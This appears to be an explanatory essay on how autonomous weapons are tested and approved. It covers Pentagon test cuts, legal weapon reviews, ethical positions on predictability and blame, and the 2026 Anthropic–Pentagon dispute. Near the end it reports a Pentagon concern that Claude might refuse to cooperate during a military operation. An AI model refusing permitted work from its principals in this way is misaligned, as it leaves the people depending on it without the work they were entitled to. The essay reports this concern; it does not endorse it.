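Hegseth defended the wider effort to buy weapons faster in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would rather waste some money on weapons that don't work than make troops wait for ones that do. This is a good argument for an interceptor that can fail only by missing its target, but the two risks are harder to separate for a robot that chooses its own targets. A classifier that mistakes buses for tanks starts as an acquisition problem and becomes an operational one when the army deploys the robot.

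Schmidt and Guertin, the office's last two directors before the cuts, answered this argument two months before Hegseth made it. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they claim that cutting tests can slow the use of new weapons, because commanders hesitate to rely on machines whose limits they don't know. They accept that automation and simulation can make testers more productive, but they object that the Pentagon let people go before it had reliable tools to replace them, and that few projects had yet used automated methods for a true operational test in battlefield conditions.

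Schmidt and Guertin ran the office, so we would expect them to value it highly, and they offer no data showing that commanders avoid poorly tested weapons. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, trusted a machine more than its record justified, a danger Schmidt and Guertin also recognise. If commanders sometimes make the same mistake with untested weapons, cutting tests may speed up fielding after all, because commanders would accept weapons they have too little reason to trust.

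Testers can also save time without learning less about a system. GAO has recommended bringing them into programmes earlier, testing in short repeated rounds, and using *digital twins*, which are detailed computer models of particular systems. The Pentagon told GAO that it agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations on test policy, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that his department had not yet carried out any of the recommendations.

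### Twenty-five years of reports

The test office reports every year on how major weapons have performed. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, took 25 years of these unclassified reports off the public web. The department said it feared that enemies could use AI to combine scattered details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. People with a military access card can still read the reports on a secure network.

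In the letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of Congress ask Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. They cite the law on the test office, which requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight told Bloomberg that a separate 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

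The department has some reason to worry. A report that a drone loses its way under a certain kind of jamming would be useful to an enemy, and software can now search thousands of pages for such remarks. But the old reports had been public for years, and any serious enemy could have copied them. Removing them now mostly affects people who didn't keep copies, such as researchers and journalists. Withholding future reports would keep new weaknesses from enemies, but the public might then first learn of a robot's known fault from an accident.

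### Duplicate tests and missing evidence

Some of the Pentagon's recent measures remove redundant tests. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the department to approve counter-drone weapons more quickly. These weapons may be fighting robots if they fire automatically. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must now use another service or agency's results if it has already tested the same thing. The services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

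Suppose the Army has run 300 clean trials of an interceptor in the desert, and the Marines want to use the same model with the same software in a similar desert. Another 300 trials would take a month and add little to safety. If the Marines want to use it on a humid island among fishing boats, however, relying on the Army's trials would still save a month but leave them without the evidence they most need, about salt, heat and boats. The memo limits reuse to commanders facing the same threat, which helps, but two places with the same enemy drones may differ in everything else.

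The memo also allows *interim approvals*, which let operators start using a weapon while officials finish the long-term documentation, provided testing points to a low or manageable risk. This skips no testing if the trials are complete and only the paperwork is missing, but if officials call the risk manageable after only 30 clean trials, the weapon enters service with little evidence that it is safe. An interim approval is much safer if it expires on a fixed date unless more test results arrive.

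An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central counter-drone task force. This discourages lazy refusals, but it may make a cautious official reluctant to ask for more trials. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. That is reasonable as long as they know both risks, and they learn the risk of using the weapon through testing.

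Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that come from department policy rather than law, and it lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Because the testing section of Directive 3000.09 is department policy, the board might be able to waive tests that the directive's own waiver leaves in place. It could not waive the operational tests that the law requires before the largest programmes begin full production, but a cheap attack drone usually isn't part of such a programme.

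| Measure | What it removes | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing another service's results | Repeated trials | None if the system and conditions match |
| No second safety review for the same use | Repeated analysis | Small, though a second team might notice something new |
| Interim approval | Waiting time | None if only documents are missing, serious if trials are |
| Waiver of the senior review | An outside check | The trials may be the same, but fewer people question them |
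| Smaller test office | Independent scrutiny | Faults are more likely to go unrecorded |
| Waiver of testing by the board | The trials themselves | Direct loss |

### What a lawyer needs to know

International law requires states to review weapons but leaves the testing to them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers usually take this duty to cover the weapon's normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse.

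For a rifle, the reviewers can rely on a few known facts about the bullet and the wounds it makes, because a soldier chooses the target. For a robot, they also need to know whether it can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. They need separate results for each setting, so that a lawyer can, for example, approve the robot for open ground but forbid it in villages. If she saw only a high average score, she might approve it for use everywhere. She also needs to know which situations the testers left out. If no test included a surrender, nobody can tell her whether the robot will respect one.

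Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys an autonomous weapon and again when it modifies one. If a robot retrains itself every night, it isn't obvious which changes count as modifications, and a review from last month may not cover the current version.

Under the counter-drone memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. That may be plenty of time to read a good file, but it isn't enough to fill large gaps in the test evidence. If a lawyer asked for more trials on the first day and a crew ran ten a day, she would have 100 by the deadline. Even if none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 3%. The rule works only if "the information they need" includes proper test results, so that the ten days don't start until the lawyers have them.

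More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but only a minority, including Britain, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, are known to have a standing procedure for these reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. States rarely publish the results, and the Protocol doesn't create a body to check them. A government can say it has met its obligation whether it requires ten trials of a robot or 10,000.

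### Britain and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules for military AI in November 2024, in a directive called JSP 936. They cover all defence uses of AI, from office software to weapons. Project teams must manage risks throughout a system's life, including through verification and validation, and senior officers are personally responsible for making sure this happens. Like the American directive, the rules describe a process and let the people in charge decide how much testing to do. Britain has also said that it won't use weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording gives the people in charge similar freedom over how closely a person must supervise the robot.

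China has published much less about how it tests its weapons. The clearest public statement of its position is a paper it submitted to the UN talks in 2022, which separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature concerns predictability, but a weapon apparently has to have all five to count as unacceptable. Under that reading, a robot that learns unpredictably would not be banned if people could stop it. China wants acceptable weapons to be reliable and under human control, but the paper doesn't explain how a state should show this or how many trials would be enough.

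### Two more years in Geneva

The UN talks have produced little on testing so far. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One is that designing, developing, testing and deploying these weapons should include assessing and reducing risk. Another repeats the duty to review new weapons. The principles don't set a failure rate or a standard of predictability, and they aren't legally binding.

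UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Instead, the Convention's review conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years drafting an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the government experts who write it will also recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

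Nearly 100 states had pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. A common testing standard is therefore unlikely there, because each state would have to accept limits on its own weapons and perhaps show rivals how well they work. States might agree more easily to require testing under realistic conditions, since the Pentagon already requires it, but each state would decide what counts as realistic.

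States that want a treaty could negotiate elsewhere. In a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, so three or four opponents couldn't stop it from starting talks. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the opponents include some of the leading makers of these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome in Geneva and wants binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

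## How predictable must a robot be before it may be used?

Suppose a loitering munition that searches for tanks by itself has completed 300 trials, all on open ground by day, without attacking the wrong target. By the usual calculation, it probably attacks the wrong target on fewer than 1 in 100 missions of that kind. Lawyers, philosophers and soldiers disagree about whether an army may now use it, partly because they disagree about what the army needs to know first.

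### The Red Cross and the commander's duties

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It also recommended that states prohibit robots that target people, and limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation.

Its case against unpredictable robots starts from the law of war. People who plan attacks must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. They must also call off an attack if they expect it to do more harm to civilians than the military advantage can justify. The argument then runs as follows:

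1. These duties belong to people, who cannot hand them over to a machine.
2. To fulfil them, a commander must judge before the attack what the weapon will hit and how much it may harm civilians.
3. She cannot judge this if she cannot predict the weapon's effects in that place at that time.
4. So she cannot lawfully use such a weapon.

One objection is that commanders never know exactly what a weapon will do, since even a gunner can't say where the next shell will land. The Red Cross can reply that it is asking for roughly what a gunner already has, because a gunner knows how far shells scatter. Our munition might fly six kilometres in the wrong direction and hit a bus. To judge whether that is likely today, the commander needs to know its failure rate, what it mistakes for a tank, and whether any such things are in the area.

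The word "explain" is harder to defend. The Red Cross is concerned with explaining the weapon's effects, so it may be enough for investigators to find out afterwards that, say, the munition mistook a long roof rack for a gun barrel. They may be unable to do so if the munition was destroyed and sent back no video. If "explain" instead meant tracing every label back through the numbers in a neural network, the ban would cover almost every robot with a trained classifier.

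The Red Cross's "sufficiently" is as vague as the "sufficient confidence" in the Pentagon's directive, and neither organization gives a number. The vagueness matters less in the Red Cross's scheme because it includes other limits. If states allowed such a munition only where there were no civilians, a commander could tolerate much more uncertainty about what it would attack.

### Whom to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies may not use highly autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they do. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) summarises his argument before attacking it. Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks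 whom we should put on trial when an AI does it, and rejects all three candidates he considers.

The designers built the aircraft to learn from experience and to act in ways they hadn't scripted. If they succeeded, they could neither predict nor control the bombing. The commander gave an order that the aircraft didn't follow, and we don't normally blame officers when a subordinate disobeys them. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it can't suffer. It might make sense to punish a future machine that could suffer, but its life would then matter morally too, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to war in place of a soldier. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concludes that armies may not use weapons like this.

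The argument's weak point is the inference that people aren't to blame for what they can't predict. A man who fires a rifle into a crowd with his eyes shut can't predict whom he will hit, and we blame him more because of that. Simpson and Müller make a similar point with child soldiers. Adults who arm a child can't be sure what the child will do, but they are responsible for the killings because they gave a weapon to someone who wasn't competent to use it. It is likewise negligent to let a learner driver drive off alone.

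Sparrow also had in mind a more advanced machine than our munition, one that acts for reasons and to some extent chooses its own goals. The munition compares a score with a threshold. Its behavior may surprise the people who gave it the goal of finding tanks, but they still made the decision to hunt tanks.

### Failure that engineers tolerate

Simpson and Müller propose replacing Sparrow's account with one from engineering. A *tolerance level* is the degree of reliability a system ought to reach, given how bad the consequences of failure would be, who would bear them, and how expensive it would be to make the system more reliable.

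Their example is a bridge open to vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the official who inspected it. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood would have done more good elsewhere.

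For a fighting robot, public authorities would set the tolerated rate of attacks on civilians, manufacturers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robot only in the conditions for which that rate was set. Anyone who failed in one of these tasks would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their jobs, the robot might still kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants it attacked, and nobody would be to blame for that. Simpson and Müller accept that this leaves a smaller version of Sparrow's responsibility gap.

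They accept it provided that the robot puts enemy civilians at less risk than an army of human soldiers would, and that the risk is as low as technology allows.

But an army that sends robots removes the danger to its own soldiers and leaves foreign civilians exposed to the robots' mistakes. To show when this is fair, Simpson and Müller compare several ways of reducing a risk to 20 million people, two of them borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. The table's names for these options are new.

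| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The sacrifice saves more lives than the equal cut, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die. The unequal cut leaves everybody safer than doing nothing, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that using robots that make fewer mistakes than soldiers is like the unequal cut, so civilians have good reason to accept it. If the robots are more dangerous to civilians than soldiers are, the civilians are like the million people in the sacrifice, and the army may not use the robots.

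This is a good answer in principle, but people can only apply it if they can measure how often the robot fails. Simpson and Müller's own example of a drug shows the difficulty. If a patient hallucinates after taking mefloquine, a malaria drug, regulators have to know how many people took it without hallucinating before they can tell whether the drug is worse than its tolerance level allows. They can find out because thousands of patients take the drug and doctors report what happens to them.

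Suppose that the tolerated rate for our munition is one wrongful engagement in 1,000 missions, but the true rate is one in 200. The munition would have a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. In its first 100 missions in war, it would have a 61% chance of making no wrongful attacks. If it did hit a bus, the manufacturer could point out that a munition that met the standard would also have had almost a 10% chance of at least one such attack. Investigators might suspect that the manufacturer had missed the standard, but they couldn't prove it from the number of wrongful attacks alone.

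Under Simpson and Müller's rule, whoever breached the tolerance level is to blame, but with little testing nobody can tell whether anyone did. The official who approved the munition without knowing its failure rate is still in much the same position as the parent who gave the learner the keys, so Sparrow's argument still fails. Simpson and Müller want authorities to license robots only after thorough testing and inspection. Although their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", this requirement nearly amounts to a ban on any robot whose failure rate nobody can measure.

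They were more hopeful about this in 2015, when they thought it feasible that within a decade robots would accurately tell armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary vehicles by heat and shape, and that other robots could identify the pick-up trucks on which Islamic State mounted machine guns. They granted that fighters would quickly learn which camouflage worked, but did not think this undermined their claim. It does at least make measured failure rates less reliable, because they can go out of date when fighters change their camouflage.

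### Better than a soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin compares the robot with the soldier it replaces. He argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could come to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. On this view, an army may use robots if doing so reduces the number of people wrongly killed, even if the robots still make mistakes. Armies don't test soldiers in every situation they may meet, so it seems unreasonable to require this of a robot.

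Soldiers' records are bad enough to make this a serious argument. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting a civilian or damaging property. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people.

But none of these figures is an error rate comparable with the munition's. To calculate one, an army would have to know how often soldiers had somebody in their sights and rightly held their fire, which nobody records. The rate must also vary enormously between a rested unit in daylight and a frightened one at a checkpoint at night. A robot that fails on 1% of missions might be safer than the frightened unit but more dangerous than the rested one. Simpson and Müller's first condition also depends on this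 missing error rate.

Robots and soldiers would also need to face the same situations for their records to be comparable. If commanders send robots into the desert and soldiers into towns, the robots will have the better record even if they are worse at telling civilians from combatants.

Armies test soldiers in very few situations, but they have a lot of other evidence about how people behave. A recruit has spent 19 years watching people hide, beg, panic and give up, so his sergeant can reasonably expect him to understand that a man waving a shirt on a broom handle is surrendering, although this was never part of his training. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, borrow a distinction between trust based on predictability and trust based on values. We trust a friend in a situation new to both of us because we know what she cares about. It is much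 harder to trust a machine in this way, so we have to rely more on tests.

A network learns whatever separates its labelled examples, which may have nothing to do with what its designers intended. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed this in 2016 by deliberately training a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. It learned to detect the snow, so it called a husky a wolf if there was snow behind it. People also mistake huskies for wolves, but rarely because of snow in the background.

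Soldiers sometimes generalise badly too. In Iraq, American soldiers at checkpoints shot at families whose drivers hadn't understood the signal to stop. Still, an officer can foresee that tired, scared men will misread a speeding car, and can put up clearer signs. Networks trained on millions of varied pictures generalise much better than the wolf detector, as Arkin's supporters could point out, but an army can find out how well a particular network generalises only by testing it on unfamiliar scenes.

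If one soldier misreads a gesture, the soldier beside him may read it correctly and shout at him to stop. Copies of a robot share the same flaws, so they may all misread it. An army that applied Arkin's standard would therefore have to compare robots and soldiers on the chance of many errors at once, as well as on average performance.

### Testing before the war starts

Regan, an American law professor, and Davidovic, a philosopher, treat testing as a duty that begins in peacetime. Just war theory has traditionally dealt with when a state may go to war and how it may fight. They work on the newer question of how a state may justly prepare for war. They argue that a state wrongs people by fielding a badly tested weapon, whatever it later does with the weapon, because poor testing makes unjust killing more likely. They apply this to all weapons that use AI in targeting, including those where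 a person makes the final decision.

They don't demand certainty. They admit that the range of situations to test is "immense, if not infinite", and suggest that testers may have to stop insisting on precise figures for risk and make sure instead that a weapon fails harmlessly. They propose four ways of coping:

- Testers examine the parts as well as the whole. They test the algorithm, the way operators work with it, the assembled system, and finally the system in the hands of real users.
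- Testing continues for as long as the weapon is in service, and testers repeat some of it when the surroundings change or when the weapon has changed so much that it is effectively a new one.
- The armed forces release the weapon's abilities gradually, in the way that hospitals let junior doctors do more without supervision as they gain experience.
- Testers compare the weapon with the alternatives, including leaving part of the job to a person.

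Testing in modules saves a lot of work. If engineers replace the munition's classifier, they don't have to test its engine again. But modules that pass separately may fail together, as happened with the Navy's drone boats off California, so the final tests still have to cover the whole machine.

Gradual release could help more with our munition. An army might first use it in combat with an operator who approves every attack. If the munition proposed 1,000 targets and operators rejected four as wrong, the army could estimate a failure rate of 0.4% from real combat without carrying out those four attacks. Operators who trust the munition too much will miss some of its mistakes, and the record will leave out missions on which jamming cut the link. Even so, the army would learn far more than from another few hundred trials in the desert, at less risk to bystanders than if it let the munition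 attack by itself.

### Delay and rivals

Many soldiers would say that such testing takes too long. An invaded country cannot spend a year on trials while missiles land on its cities, and its enemy may not test at all. If only one side waits, it may lose the war and any chance of enforcing its standards.

Part of the delay comes down to money. Ten crews could finish in 30 days the trials that would take one crew 300 days. Apart from the price of the munitions, a state at peace has no good reason not to hire them. A state that has just been invaded may not have the extra crews or even 30 days to spare.

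The argument about rivals is stronger, but it applies to some tests more than others. An army gains little by skipping tests of whether its drones can find tanks under jamming, because it will suffer for it in battle. It suffers much less if it skips tests of whether they attack buses, because civilians bear the harm. A rival that doesn't care about civilians can therefore save time by skipping the tests that protect them, and its opponents will feel pressure to do the same.

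Regan and Davidovic agree that a state may build these weapons because others are building them, but they think states create part of the pressure themselves. In a *security dilemma*, one state arms to feel safer, others feel less safe and arm too, and all of them hurry. AI makes this worse because nobody can tell from a photograph of a drone whether its software chooses targets. Regan and Davidovic want states to stop boasting about decisive advantages and an "arms race", to tell each other how they test, and perhaps to let outsiders watch a system work. A state could do this without revealing its weapons' weaknesses, but rivals would struggle to check that the drones on display ran the same software as the ones in its warehouses.

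Simpson and Müller were also unconvinced that military rivalry makes restraint hopeless, because most states had agreed in 1997 to give up anti-personnel landmines. That example is less convincing now that Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have decided to leave the treaty because they fear Russia. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### What Anthropic told the Pentagon

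The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about who decides whether a system is reliable enough to use. It concerned *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, rather than the small classifiers inside most drones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that these models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

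According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei told officials that this view came from how Anthropic trained and tested Claude. The company is well placed to know how its models fail. But his statement doesn't include a failure rate, so outsiders can't check the models against any tolerance level or compare them with soldiers.

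The Pentagon's replies didn't include one either. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military himself. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon raised a different worry about reliability in court, where it said it feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. An army has reason to care about both kinds of failure, and testers would have to measure them separately.

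The argument was about a possible future use. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

The lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars the company from military contracts. They don't address how often Claude would choose a wrong target. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit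 Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November.

### What the munition would still need

The table applies each position to the munition with 300 clean trials, assuming the army wants to use it on open ground by day. Where a position doesn't specify a number, the numbers in the table are only examples.

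| Position | What the army would still need |
|---|---|
| Red Cross | Knowledge of what the munition mistakes for a tank, and limits that keep it away from civilians |
| Sparrow | Someone who can fairly answer for its killings, which no number of trials would provide if it chose its own goals |
| Simpson and Müller | A tolerance level set by a public authority. At 1 in 100 the munition has just passed, while 1 in 1,000 would take about 2,700 more clean trials. The army must also show that it is safer than soldiers and that no safer design is feasible |
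| Arkin | The error rate of soldiers in the same conditions. If it is 2%, the munition is probably better already. If it is 0.5%, showing this would take about 300 more clean trials |
| Regan and Davidovic | A legal review, tests with real operators, a gradual release, and new tests whenever the software or surroundings change |
| The case for speed | Nothing more, if it is likely to save more lives than its mistakes will cost |
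| Anthropic | If a frontier model chose the targets, better reliability and proper oversight, with no number of trials stated |

If the army wanted to send the munition into a town instead, it would have no trial results from there. Arkin's comparison would lack the robot's error rate as well as the soldiers'. Even an officer who cared only about speed could not say whether the munition would save more lives than it took, because he would have no estimate of how many people it would kill by mistake.
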